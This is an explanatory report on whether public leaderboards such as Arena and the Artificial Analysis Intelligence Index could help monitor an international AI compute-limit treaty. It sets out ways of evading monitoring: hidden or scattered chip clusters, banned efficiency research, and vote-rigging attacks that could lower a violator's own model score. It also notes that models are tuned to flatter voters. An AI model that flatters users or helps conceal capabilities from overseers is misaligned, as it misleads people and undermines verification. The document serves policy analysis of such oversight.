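# Public AI capability leaderboards as monitoring signals for AI agreements

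## Why an AI agreement might watch capability scores

Public AI leaderboards rank AI models by some measure of performance. People often cite two of them when arguing about which company or country is ahead. On Arena, formerly called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena, a visitor types a question, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site turns these votes into a rating for each model. Artificial Analysis, a testing company, runs each model through a set of tests and publishes a weighted average of the results, called the Intelligence Index. A model can rise on one leaderboard without rising on the other, because Arena measures which answers people prefer, while the Intelligence Index measures what a model gets right.

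People choosing a model and model developers are the main users of these rankings, but governments might start using them too. If states or companies agreed to keep frontier models (those at or near the highest general capability reached at a given date) below some limit, each party would worry that another was secretly developing more capable models. An unexpected rise in a public ranking might reveal this. How much the parties would need that evidence depends on what else they could observe, which in turn depends on what the agreement limits.

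### Why most proposals count compute

An agreement could restrict training large models, possessing the chips used to train them, researching better training methods, or releasing models above some level of ability. Most published proposals cap training compute. Compute is the amount of calculation used to train or run a model, and engineers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are roughly single additions or multiplications.

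Proposed compute caps differ by a factor of ten thousand, which reflects how little anyone knows about the scale at which AI becomes dangerous. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) suggested 10^21 FLOP. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of such proposals, lists others at 10^23, 10^24 and 10^25. The highest comes from the campaign group PauseAI and matches the threshold above which European Union law classes a general-purpose model as a systemic risk.

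For example, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) contains the full text of a draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that expects powerful AI built under current conditions to kill everyone. The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors physically present at the site, and smaller runs would need no permission. Nobody could further train a model that predates the agreement with more than 10^23 FLOP. The 10^24 limit is lower than the compute already used to train frontier models when the paper came out. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with downloadable parameters, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, and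 by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had passed 10^24.

Scher and colleagues say they would rather limit capability itself, but they use training compute as a proxy because nobody can predict with confidence what a model will be able to do before it is trained. A developer can estimate the FLOP of a run in advance, and an inspector can check the estimate. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 similarly capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons, so the two sides did not have to agree on which weapons were too destructive.

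Compute also has the advantage of being physical. Frontier training takes thousands of specialised chips, which very few companies can make. Nvidia designs most of them, Taiwan's TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and a single Dutch firm, ASML, builds the lithography machines that the process requires. Inspectors could follow chips from the factory to the data centre and then monitor how the data centre uses them. Sites with more than 100,000 H100-class chips (the H100 is a standard Nvidia data-centre chip) are hard to hide because of their footprint and power draw. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find sites with about 10,000 chips. They are unsure about sites with 1,000, and they expect sites with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find.

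Their draft covers small sites with a rule about clusters. Any linked group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, must be in a declared facility that inspectors can enter. An H100 can perform about 2 × 10^15 low-precision operations per second, so sixteen of them at half their top speed perform about 1.6 × 10^16. At that rate, a training run on a legal, unmonitored cluster could reach the reporting threshold of 10^22 FLOP in a week but would need two years to reach the prohibited level of 10^24.

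### How compute could drop out of sight

All this assumes that dangerous training needs many chips concentrated in a few places. Several developments could make this assumption false, and Scher and colleagues discuss most of them as threats to their own scheme.

Better algorithms and data steadily reduce the compute developers need to reach a given capability. Scher and colleagues use a historical estimate of a threefold drop every year. At that rate, a capability that needs C operations when the agreement begins needs C/3^t after t years. The draft's two main thresholds differ by a factor of 100, and 3^t reaches 100 when t is about 4.2. On that trend, if training a model takes a run just large enough to be forbidden at signing, a little over four years later it will take a run too small to require reporting. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the network design behind nearly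 all current language models, cut the necessary compute about sevenfold.

The draft tries to prevent this by banning research into more efficient training, but research is harder to inspect than chips. A large effort would probably be noticed, but a few people using ordinary hardware might not be. If some research continues despite the ban, models below the thresholds will get stronger while the thresholds stay the same.

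MIRI's *Summary* of a 2024 report on verification methods points out that monitoring large data centres gives cheaters a reason to split a training run among many small ones. This is difficult because the chips in a large run have to exchange data very quickly. The draft therefore treats fast connections between machines as one sign of a cluster, and it bans research into training methods that could work without monitored sites.

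A state could also build a secret facility. Scher and colleagues judged in 2025 that large secret government sites probably did not exist yet, but that this might change as governments recognized the stakes. More efficient chips would make such a site easier to hide because it would draw less power. The draft also relies on each government to gather the smaller clusters on its own territory. Foreign inspectors would be present, but a government that wanted to keep some chips would be well placed to do so.

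A limit on training compute works best when one huge run produces most of a model's ability. Developers now also get large gains from reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task and training strengthens whatever worked, and from letting a finished model compute for longer before it answers. The draft counts reinforcement learning as training, but much of that work consists of a model generating text, which may look a lot like ordinary customer service from outside. A training limit doesn't cover the extra computation a finished model does before it answers. Scher and colleagues cite this extra computation as an early sign that their approach could become less effective if it is delayed, and they concede that nobody knows how hard it would be to monitor what finished models are doing.

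### Looking at outputs

If the inputs to AI development become hard to see, the parties to an agreement could monitor what the models can do. Hidden chips, scattered chips, better algorithms and longer calculation can all produce a system that performs better than the agreement allows. Once outsiders can use that system, they can measure its performance without knowing how its developer built it.

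Arms control offers a partial precedent. Under START I, the 1991 treaty that cut American and Soviet nuclear arsenals, each side had to give the other almost all the sensor data that its missiles transmitted during test flights, along with the equipment and information needed to read it, so that the other could check how the missiles performed. An important difference is that no developer has to enter its best model in a public leaderboard.

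Proposals for verifying AI agreements already include capability tests that are more controlled than public leaderboards. MIRI describes evaluations in which states run only mutually approved code inside secure areas of a chip. This could confirm that the model being tested is the one that came out of training, which would expose a party that substituted a weaker one. MIRI also says that, as of 2026, capabilities are still advancing faster than evaluators can keep up. The draft treaty provides for evaluations of models in the monitored band between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, which would help the inspectorate notice if algorithms were improving despite the ban.

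MIRI doesn't list any public leaderboard among its methods, but Scher and colleagues use Artificial Analysis's figures as background. Their chart of training compute shows Intelligence Index scores beside the model names, and they cite the company's comparison of countries when they estimate that an American pause might last about six months before the nearest Chinese developer caught up. This is an informal version of the monitoring discussed here, since it uses a public score to judge who is ahead and by how much.

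### What a monitoring signal must deliver

A score that supports an estimate in a policy paper may not be enough to justify accusing a state of cheating. A monitoring signal has to produce few misses and few false alarms, arrive in time, and stay reliable even if the state or developer being monitored tries to manipulate it.

A miss occurs when a party breaks the limit and the score shows no sign of it. A false alarm occurs when the score jumps even though the party has kept to the limit, perhaps because the developer found a lawful way to do better on the test. Lowering the threshold for suspicion catches more violations but also flags more compliant developers. Because violations are presumably rare, even a modest false-alarm rate can produce far more false alarms than real ones. Suppose, for illustration, that the parties check 20 developers every quarter and that one of the year's 80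 checks falls on a real violation. If the signal catches 80% of violations and wrongly flags 5% of compliant developers at each check, the parties can expect 0.8 true alarms and about four false ones a year, so only about one alarm in six is real.

One in six is probably tolerable if an alarm leads only to a question or a closer look at power records. It is harder to accept if an alarm leads straight to an inspection. The draft treaty allows at most 20 challenge inspections a year in any one country, and each needs the consensus of an executive council that initially consists of the United States and China. Either country could therefore block an inspection of its own sites, and a doubtful alarm would give it a defensible reason to do so.

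Rankings can reveal a dangerous model only after it has been trained, whereas Scher and colleagues want to stop it before then. The developer must also have let outsiders use the model, and may have been working with it internally for some time by that point. The draft gives a state 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself, so evidence that is several months old would be very late by comparison. A ranking might still help by showing that one training run broke the limit before the next, larger one begins.

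The hardest requirement for a leaderboard to meet is probably that the monitored party cannot easily manipulate the signal. A developer chooses whether to submit a model, which version to submit and when, whereas a data centre's owner cannot choose whether it gives off heat. Developers currently want high scores, so the familiar abuses push scores up. A party under a limit would instead have reason to keep its strongest model off the rankings or make it look weaker than it is. Experience with inflated scores is therefore only a partial guide to how rankings would behave under an agreement.

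### Where things stand in December 2026

No international agreement limits frontier AI. The United States has a voluntary domestic agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump signed on 29 September 2026 with executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that each company should have internal controls that monitor what its models can do, an internal team that checks the controls, an outside auditor who checks them again, and a board committee that receives the reports. None of these measures caps compute or capability.

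The accord creates no new legal requirements either, though its text leaves room for later laws. Trump called it "morally binding". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it but told reporters it was only "a start", according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that Trump also said he was considering a ten-person board to police the safety of AI tools.

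Governments are talking to each other about AI, but not yet about limits. During Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in late September, the United States and China agreed to open a channel for AI-related incidents and to hold a dialogue on risks and benefits in November, according to Wu's *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). It is unclear whether that dialogue took place on schedule. The two presidents met again on 19 November at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, where Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI and Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, EconoTimes reported in *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

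One understanding did come out of Shenzhen. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither side has explained how this will work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). At the United Nations, Singapore has proposed a framework convention on AI safety.

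*Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) lists AI chips and export controls among the big disputes that the summit left open. A treaty that counts chips would require the US and China to let each other's inspectors into their data centres while they still disagree about who may buy the chips. Officials in both countries can already read public capability leaderboards without the other's permission.

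## How crowdsourced votes become a ranking, and how votes can be rigged

In the week of 16 to 22 November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon was first on Arena's text leaderboard with a score of 1527. The best Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, was 22nd with 1488. A gap of 21 places sounds large, and a gap of 39 points is hard to interpret without knowing the scale. The ranks and scores come from the votes of many thousands of people, who each picked one answer over another.

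### From one vote to a score

After a visitor picks one of the two anonymous answers or calls a tie, Arena reveals which models wrote them. According to Arena's *FAQ*, only votes cast before the names appear affect the ranking.

Arena picks the two models mostly at random. Under its current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, public models have roughly equal chances of being picked, with some adjustments. In an earlier version, dated 30 April 2026, Arena mentioned showing new and leading models more often. One of the two may be an unreleased model under a code name, and developers may test several such variants before a launch. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) investigated this practice. A public model needs at least 1,000 votes before Arena lists it.

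Arena turns the votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking competitors who meet in pairs. If model A has score A and model B has score B, then

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((B − A)/400))

Two models with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning a vote. A lead of 100 points gives the stronger model a 64% chance, and a lead of 400 gives it 91%, or odds of ten to one. Only the difference between scores matters, so adding 1,000 points to every model's score would not change any prediction.

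To find the scores, a computer searches for the set of numbers that makes the recorded votes most probable. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) explains how this worked for an older set of Arena votes. A clear choice counted as two wins for the chosen model, a tie counted as one win for each model, and Arena fixed the scale by setting Mixtral 8x7B's score at 1114. Because the computer fits all the scores together, every vote moves every score a little, including those of models that weren't in the battle. For example, if B starts beating C more often, B's score rises, and so does A's if A has beaten B before.

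The formula relies on assumptions that are only roughly true. It gives each model a single strength, so a model that is strong at code and weak at poetry gets one score for both, which depends on how many visitors ask for code. It also treats votes as independent draws from one stable population of people and prompts. Finally, it assumes that the choice of which models to pair doesn't distort the result. Arena addresses this last problem by reweighting votes so that a pair shown twice as often doesn't count twice as much.

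Changes in what people ask are harder to handle. *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models* (Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil, 2024) points out that a score fitted to all the votes at once settles on a model's true strength if that strength is fixed, but doesn't adapt when the mix of samples changes. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), Arena changed the mix on 12 May 2026, when it began counting votes from the tenth of ordinary one-model chats that it had been turning into battles. The prompts in these chats were longer and harder and involved more coding, and Arena warned that scores might shift slightly. Someone monitoring an agreement could mistake such a shift for a developer's progress.

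Researchers at the University of Michigan (2025) compared several rating methods and thought Bradley-Terry could be the best for large datasets in which every model has a similar number of comparisons. Bradley-Terry has no settings to adjust, whereas the rankings from Elo, the chess rating system, depended heavily on its settings. Arena's dataset is large, but the number of comparisons varies a lot between models. In November, Claude Opus 4.6 had about twenty times as many votes as Gemini 4 Carbon.

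### Reading the scores of November 2026

The scores below come from IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly report on Arena by a Chinese technology news site. The last column shows the formula's results.

| Rank | Model | Developer | Score | Votes | Predicted wins for Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | 1527 ±10 | 4,262 | – |
| 2 | Gemini 4 Argon | Google | 1520 ±5 | 27,193 | 51% |
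| 4 | Muse Wonder | Meta | 1511 ±6 | 16,158 | 52% |
| 7 | Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 1503 ±9 | 5,216 | 53% |
| 8 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | 1503 ±3 | 84,188 | 53% |
| 22 | Kimi K3 | Moonshot | 1488 ±4 | 44,364 | 56% |

For Carbon against Fable 5.2, B − A is −24, so the formula gives Carbon a 1/(1 + 10^(−0.06)), or about 53%, chance of winning. Against Kimi K3, Carbon leads by 39 points, which raises its chance to about 56%. Carbon, the top-ranked chat model, would therefore lose about 44 of 100 battles without ties to Kimi K3, the best Chinese model. Kimi K3 ranks 22nd mainly because so many models have nearly the same score.

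The ± figures are 95% confidence intervals, and they depend mostly on the number of votes. When models are evenly matched, the margin is roughly 680 divided by the square root of the vote count, so halving it takes four times as many votes. At Arena's minimum of 1,000 votes, the margin would be about 22 points, compared with a gap of 26 points between first and tenth place that week.

For this reason, Arena has also published a "rank spread" since November 2025. A model's best possible rank is one plus the number of models whose intervals lie entirely above its own. Its worst is one plus the number of other models whose intervals reach above the bottom of its own. Carbon could have ranked anywhere from first to third, and Fable 5.2 anywhere from third to tenth or lower. Carbon and Argon were only seven points apart, and confirming a gap that small would take about 9,500 direct battles.

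Ranks also move when nothing has happened to the model. Kimi K3 was 20th with 1487 points in the previous week's edition of IT之家's *AI大模型周榜*. It then gained a point but fell two places because new models had entered above it. Another Moonshot model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, lost three points and fell five places. A monitor should watch scores and intervals and pay little attention to rank.

Kimi K3's interval lies well below that of Google's Carbon, so a monitor could be fairly confident that Arena's visitors preferred Carbon. The monitor still wouldn't know how much more capable Carbon is, because a model can be much better at difficult work and lead only slightly in votes. Suppose two models do equally well on nine prompts out of ten because the prompts are easy, and the stronger model wins 85% of the rest. It wins 53.5% overall, a lead of about 24 rating points, the same as Carbon's lead over Fable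 5.2.

Something like this may be happening to Anthropic's models. Arena first listed Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Nine months later it had the same text score as Fable 5.2, the company's newest model. On Arena's web development leaderboard, where visitors judge working web pages, Fable 5.2 ranked first with 1824 points. The best Chinese entry was Alibaba's Qwen4 Max with 1751, so Fable 5.2 should win about 60% of their battles. OpenAI had no model in the top ten for text but four in the top ten for web development. An inspector who followed only the text ranking could have missed most of a year's progress at Anthropic and thought OpenAI had fallen behind.

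As a partial remedy, Arena introduced a leaderboard limited to expert-level prompts in November 2025. Arena says this leaderboard separates models more sharply, but only about 5.5% of prompts qualify, so a new model takes much longer to collect enough votes.

### What voters reward

People often prefer answers for reasons that have little to do with correctness. Longer answers and answers with headings, bold type and lists tend to win. Agreeable answers probably have an advantage too. Someone who asks for an opinion on a business plan may well vote for the answer that praises it. Developers can tune a model to suit these preferences, as Meta did with a version of Llama 4 in 2025.

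The votes still have some value. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), the paper that introduced the site's method, found that crowd votes were highly consistent with experts' evaluations. But models were weaker then, and an ordinary visitor could probably spot more of their mistakes. When two answers to a hard question both look competent, a visitor who can't check them has to judge mostly by how they are written.

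Arena tries to remove the effect of presentation with what it calls style control. This adds a term to the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((B − A − k·s)/400))

Here s is a difference in style between the two answers, such as how much longer A's answer is, and k is the number of points that one unit of this difference is worth. The computer estimates k and the scores together from the votes, and can include several style features at once. If a model leads a rival by 30 points in the ordinary ranking, and its answers are usually longer by an amount worth 20 points, style control would reduce its lead to about 10.

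Style control corrects only for features a program can measure, such as the number of words and headings, and flattery is harder to measure. It can also overcorrect, since a better model's answers may be longer because they contain more information. The right correction also depends on the task. In August 2025 Arena noticed that style affected votes on search-based answers differently from votes on ordinary chat, so it went back to the plain formula for its search leaderboard while it studied why.

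Arena has since used the same technique to correct its scores for two other biases, which it found in the chats it had turned into battles. Visitors favoured the answer on the left, and models had an advantage if they came from the same company as the model that had written the earlier replies.

A monitor has two reasons to be careful with Arena scores. A developer can raise a model's score by changing how it writes, without making it more capable, which would cause a false alarm. It can also make a model much better at science or programming in ways that few visitors notice, so the score may not reflect the improvement.

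### Ranking agents by their work

Arena's newer agent leaderboard compares models by how well their sessions go, not by head-to-head votes. A visitor gives a whole job to one agent, a model that can search the web, write files and run commands. Arena picks the model at random, so if sessions with one model go better on average than sessions with the others, the model is probably the reason. In its description of the method, Arena reports about 160,000 tasks in one week, with writing code the largest category.

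As of 18 November 2026, the score was an equal-weighted average of four measures defined on Arena's help page (2026). Three depend on users: how often they confirm that a task is done, whether they praise more than they complain, and whether they accept the model's response to their corrections. The fourth is how reliably the model runs commands without causing errors. Arena reports the result as a percentage above or below the average model.

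The gaps on this leaderboard are much wider. Fable 5.2 led the agent ranking at 27.4% ±3.0 in the same week that it was seventh for text. Claude Opus 5.5 followed at 19.1%, and Qwen4-Max, the best Chinese model, scored 7.3%. The agent ranking is probably closer to what an agreement would need to track, since a pleasant tone doesn't make a broken program run. But users' reactions still make up three quarters of the score.

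The agent ranking is also harder to follow over time. Arena redefined one measure on 30 September 2026 and another on 12 October. Each model is compared with an average one, so a strong newcomer can lower everyone else's score. Releasebot's *Arena AI Release Notes* (2026), a copy of the site's announcements, lists another update on 18 November. That update anchored the scores to make them more stable and dropped a measure of how often models call tools that don't exist. Fable 5.2's score fell from 30.5% to 27.4% that week. An outsider can't easily tell how much of the fall came from the update, new competitors or chance.

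### Rigging the vote

Anyone can vote on Arena, so people can vote dishonestly. Arena hides the models' names to make this difficult, because a cheat can't support a model without knowing which answer it wrote. Two studies from January 2025 found that this protection is weak, because models' answers have recognisable patterns of wording that a simple program can learn.

Both studies simulated attacks on about 1.7 million historical votes, not on the live ranking. Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, worked with Arena's developers. They could recognise a chosen model's answers more than 95% of the time. Their simulated attacker voted for or against that model whenever an answer seemed to come from it, and otherwise abstained.

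Moving a leading model by one place usually took fewer than 1,000 votes. Pushing the top model, a version of ChatGPT, down to second place took 557 hostile votes, and pushing it down to fifth took 1,315. Lifting Claude 3.5 Sonnet from fifth to first took 3,127. An attacker would have to go through many more battles than the number of votes needed, because any one model appears in only a small share of battles. Casting the 557 votes required about 35,000 battles, which gives the site's operators a chance to notice the attack.

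*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) describes a more efficient attack. Since every vote slightly affects every score, an attacker can help a model by voting in battles where it doesn't appear. In simulations, a few hundred rigged votes were enough to improve a model's rank. With 20,000 rigged votes, the average gain was about ten places, compared with four for an attacker who voted only when the chosen model appeared. Adding 100,000 votes from honest users reduced the gains by only about one place.

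These results don't show that a few hundred votes could put any model first. Most of the models that Min and colleagues promoted were old and weak and started around 90th place. A more realistic simulation, in which the attacker sometimes misidentified models, produced average gains of three to five places, but it included only 25 models and about 23,000 votes.

Both attacks can lower a model's ranking as well as raise it. A state seeking prestige could raise its own companies' models and lower a rival's. Under an agreement that limits capability, a state that had broken the limit could vote its own model down. A state that wanted an excuse to leave the agreement could raise a rival's model until it looked like a violation. Lowering its own model would probably be easiest for a state, because a model's owner can recognise its answers more easily than anyone else can, as Huang, Nasr and colleagues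 note.

New models, which a monitor would most want to measure, are also the most exposed to vote rigging. Carbon had 4,262 votes in November. By a rough calculation, 500 extra losses to evenly matched opponents, if Arena failed to catch them, would lower its score by about 36 points and drop it out of the top ten. The same number of losses would lower the score of Opus 4.6, which had 84,188 votes, by about two points.

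### How few votes decide first place

A ranking can be fragile even if nobody cheats. Huang, Shen and colleagues asked how many votes they would have to delete from an Arena dataset to change the leader. Trying every combination would take far too long, so they estimated how much each vote affected the gap between two models, deleted the most influential ones and recalculated the scores. The recalculation confirms every change they report, but the method may miss smaller sets of votes that would also change the leader.

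Deleting two votes from a public dataset of 57,477 moved one version of GPT-4 from second place to first, ahead of another version. In those votes, the second-placed model had lost to models ranked 43rd and 45th. Surprising results like these move a score more than expected ones, just as a chess master loses more points when beaten by a beginner than by another master. Deleting three votes changed which models were in the top five.

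Other leaderboards were more robust, but often only slightly. Removing 28 of 29,845 votes changed the leader on Arena's vision leaderboard, and removing 18 of 10,501 did so on its web development leaderboard. MT-bench, which uses 80 carefully designed questions and expert judges, was much more robust: changing its leader required removing 92 of 3,355 votes, or 2.7%. But that dataset covered only six models, so the comparison is a little unfair. Crowdsourcing may not be the main problem, because rankings that used AI judges were about as fragile as those that used people, and removing 17 of 109,892 basketball games changed the top team in the same kind of ranking.

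Huang, Shen and colleagues got the two-vote result by looking for the votes whose loss would most change the ranking. Losing two votes at random would almost never matter. The two versions of GPT-4 were also practically tied. The study shows that first place can mean very little when the leading scores are close, as they were in November 2026. An agreement that required action whenever a particular country's model reached first place could depend on a couple of odd votes. A rule that required a large gap in scores, well outside both models' intervals, would be much harder to trigger by accident.

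Careless voters can have a larger effect on the ranking. Huang, Shen and colleagues cite earlier work in which replacing a tenth of the votes with random choices moved two models by up to five places.

### Defences against rigging

Huang, Nasr and colleagues break the cost of an attack into three parts:

total cost = (number of accounts × cost per account) + (number of actions × cost per action) + cost of building the detector

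Without any defences, an attacker needs only one account and a few hundred dollars, nearly all of it for the program that recognises the model. Arena can raise the cost of accounts and actions. Requiring people to log in makes each account more expensive, limiting each account's activity forces an attacker to buy more accounts, and tests that try to tell people from bots add a cost to every action. Rejecting repeated prompts would add about $2 per action, by the study's estimate. At that price, the 35,000 battles needed to push the leader down one place would cost around $77,000. That might discourage a prankster or a small company, but it is trivial for a government.

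A site can also look for suspicious voters by comparing each person's choices with those of ordinary users. This catches crude attacks, but an attacker who mostly votes like everyone else is much harder to find, and the public ranking shows how everyone else votes. Huang, Nasr and colleagues tested publishing slightly altered scores so that a site could detect anyone who voted to match the public ranking. Larger alterations caught more attackers but also distorted the order of the models. An agreement would need accurate scores, so this would be a poor choice unless the parties could see the unaltered ones.

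Min and colleagues tried discarding votes that went against a strong favourite. Even at the strictest setting, their better attacks moved the target model up six or seven places. The filter would also discard honest votes for a model that had suddenly improved, which is another drawback for monitoring.

By January 2025, Arena had protection against bots, limits on activity and checks for malicious users, and it was adding logins and further bot tests. It said then that it knew of no attempt to manipulate the ranking. In September 2025, it began removing votes from people with statistically unusual voting patterns. In January 2026, it applied its filters more consistently, including the one for answers that reveal a model's identity, and the rankings barely changed. As a further protection on the agent leaderboard, Arena doesn't reveal which model did the work, even after a user gives feedback.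 The two rigging studies predate that leaderboard, so they didn't test this protection.

Huang, Nasr and colleagues consider it almost impossible to stop an attacker with unlimited resources, who could hire many real people to vote. A state could do this, and each hired voter might look normal. Another government that suspected this could inspect the ranking code, which Arena publishes as *Arena-Rank*. But Arena releases only a fraction of the votes, so outsiders can't recalculate the full ranking without Arena's help.

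## How independent test indexes are built and kept comparable over time

Artificial Analysis produces its Intelligence Index by giving every model the same tasks and marking the results itself. Nobody votes on the Index, so hired voters can't change a model's score. Anyone relying on it still has to trust that the company tested the model customers get, and that a given score means the same thing over time. Artificial Analysis has taken sensible steps to check which model it is testing, but scores published months apart often can't be compared at all.

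### Getting hold of the model

Developers decide how to run the tests whose results they publish. Artificial Analysis co-founders George Cameron and Micah Hill-Smith gave an example in a Latent Space podcast interview, *Artificial Analysis* (2026). They said Google wanted Gemini 1.0 Ultra to beat GPT-4 on a general knowledge test, so it prepared 32 worked examples for every topic to show the model along with the questions. Cameron and Hill-Smith concluded that they would have to run every test themselves, in the same way for every model.

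Independent testers mostly reach a model through its API, the interface that lets other programs send it requests. A developer may also give them access before launch through a private address on its servers. For example, Artificial Analysis worked with Anthropic on Claude Fable 5 before its release in June 2026.

Hill-Smith acknowledged that the model behind a private address might differ from the one the public receives. His company therefore runs its tests through accounts that don't use its own web domain, so the developer can't tell who is testing. The company tells developers about this "mystery shopper" policy, and none had objected by the time of the interview. Hill-Smith said this was because each developer wants to be sure its rivals can't cheat.

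The hidden accounts should reveal whether a developer gives testers a better model than it sells, but they can't reveal a better model that it doesn't sell at all, which would worry the parties to an agreement more.

Even an honest developer may serve answers from more than one model under a single model's name. Anthropic's safety filters stopped some prompts from reaching Fable 5, and an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, could answer them in its place. According to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, this happened on roughly 8% of the tasks in the Intelligence Index, most of them about science, and Artificial Analysis counted the substitute's answers. For the next version, Fable 5.1, Artificial Analysis reported in September 2026 that substitutes had produced about 4% of the output.

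The rule for counting such answers can greatly affect a model's score. Vals AI, another testing company, scored Fable 5 in two ways on a set of graduate-level science questions. The model got 93% and came second when Vals AI included the substitute's answers, but got 56% and came 94th when it marked every refusal as a failure. A developer could therefore change a score considerably by adjusting a filter, without changing the model behind it.

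Artificial Analysis has labelled some scores on its site, especially those of older models, as estimates pending its own evaluation. Its downloadable data feed hasn't marked these estimates clearly, so a researcher who draws a trend line from the feed may mix them with measured scores.

Nobody pays to appear in the public ranking. The company earns its money from reports for businesses and private testing, and some of its testing clients build AI. It therefore has a commercial relationship with part of the industry it ranks, but it would also lose most of its value to everyone if people stopped believing the rankings.

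### Running and marking the tests

Artificial Analysis gives each model instructions but no worked examples. If a request fails for technical reasons, its software retries up to 30 times, and a person reviews any request that still fails. Many of the tests require more than a written answer, so the company built a program called Stirrup that lets a model run commands and create files. In AA-Briefcase, the company's own test of office work, a model works for up to 500 steps on an isolated computer without internet access, then submits finished documents.

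Marking depends on the task. For command-line work, a program checks the result, and the model gets credit only if every check passes. For questions with a short written answer, a language model decides whether the answer means the same as the official one. AA-Briefcase is the hardest to mark because two good reports can differ in almost every sentence. Language models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google judge whether each report meets a list of requirements and compare pairs of reports for depth and presentation. A single model decides each point, and Artificial Analysis spreads the work among the three companies' models to limit favouritism.

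All the judges on that panel come from American developers that the Index also ranks. This seems reasonable for a customer choosing a product, but it might not seem so to a Chinese government facing an accusation based partly on such scores.

The Index is a weighted average. If a model scores s₁ to s₉ on the nine tests, and the weights w₁ to w₉ add up to one, then

Index = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + w₉s₉

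AA-Briefcase produces an Elo rating rather than a percentage, so Artificial Analysis converts it before including it in the Index. According to the company's methodology page, it subtracts 500 from the rating, divides by 2,000, and limits the result to between zero and one. Claude Sonnet 5.5 had the highest rating in October 2026, 1812, which converts to 0.656. AA-Briefcase has a weight of 15%, so this added about 9.8 points to the model's Index score. The company freezes each model's rating when it adds the model, so models added later can't change it.

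Models don't answer the same way every time, so Artificial Analysis repeats some tests three or five times and averages the results. At the launch of version 4.0 in January 2026, VentureBeat reported that the company put the Index's 95% confidence interval at less than ±1%, based on more than ten repeats with certain models. That margin covers only random variation between runs, not the effects of the choice of questions, tests or weights, all of which have changed often.

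### The nine tests of version 5

On 27 October 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) released version 5 of the Index, with four categories that each carry a quarter of the weight.

| Category | Test | Task | Weight | Private or held-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase | Long business projects with many source files | 15% | Yes |
| Knowledge work | AutomationBench-AA | Office workflows across simulated business apps | 5% | Yes |
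| Knowledge work | GDP.pdf | Questions about long professional documents | 5% | No |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | Changes to real open-source software | 15% | Yes |
| Coding | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Jobs at a command line | 10% | No |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science | Scientific research workflows | 15% | No |
| Science | CritPt v2, hard subset | Research-level physics problems | 10% | Yes |
| General | AA-Omniscience | Factual questions, with credit for not inventing answers | 15% | Yes |
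| General | HLE-Diamond | Expert questions from many fields | 10% | No |

Claude Opus 5.5 led at the launch with 58 points. It scored 46% on FrontierCode, 59% on Terminal-Bench-Science, 61% on the physics problems and 68% on HLE-Diamond. With the weights above, these four tests contributed 6.9, 8.9, 6.1 and 6.8 points, about 29 in total, and the other five supplied the rest. The model's effort setting controls how much it computes before answering. At the lowest setting it scored only 35, so a score is hard to interpret without knowing the setting.

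The total also doesn't show how much models differ from test to test. Opus 5.5 came first on three of the nine tests, and five other models took first place across the remaining six. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, 12 points behind on the Index, scored highest on Terminal-Bench 4.0. If an agreement focused mainly on one dangerous skill, the average could be the wrong number to watch.

Version 5 is the first to put most of its weight, 60%, on tests whose questions or answers are kept from developers. This makes it harder to train a model on the test. But a tester has to send each question to the developer's servers to get an answer, and the developer could keep a copy, so a test is probably less private after its first run. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known test of abstract reasoning, refused to run its private questions on Fable 5 because Anthropic required all users to let it store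 prompts for 30 days.

### One model, several scores

A test stops being useful once the best models get nearly everything right. By the end of 2025, GPT-5.2 scored 97% on AIME 2025, a set of competition mathematics problems, and Gemini 3 Pro scored 90% on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge. In January 2026, Artificial Analysis dropped both tests and a programming test from the Index and added harder ones, including CritPt, a set of unpublished physics problems on which GPT-5.2 led with 11.6%.

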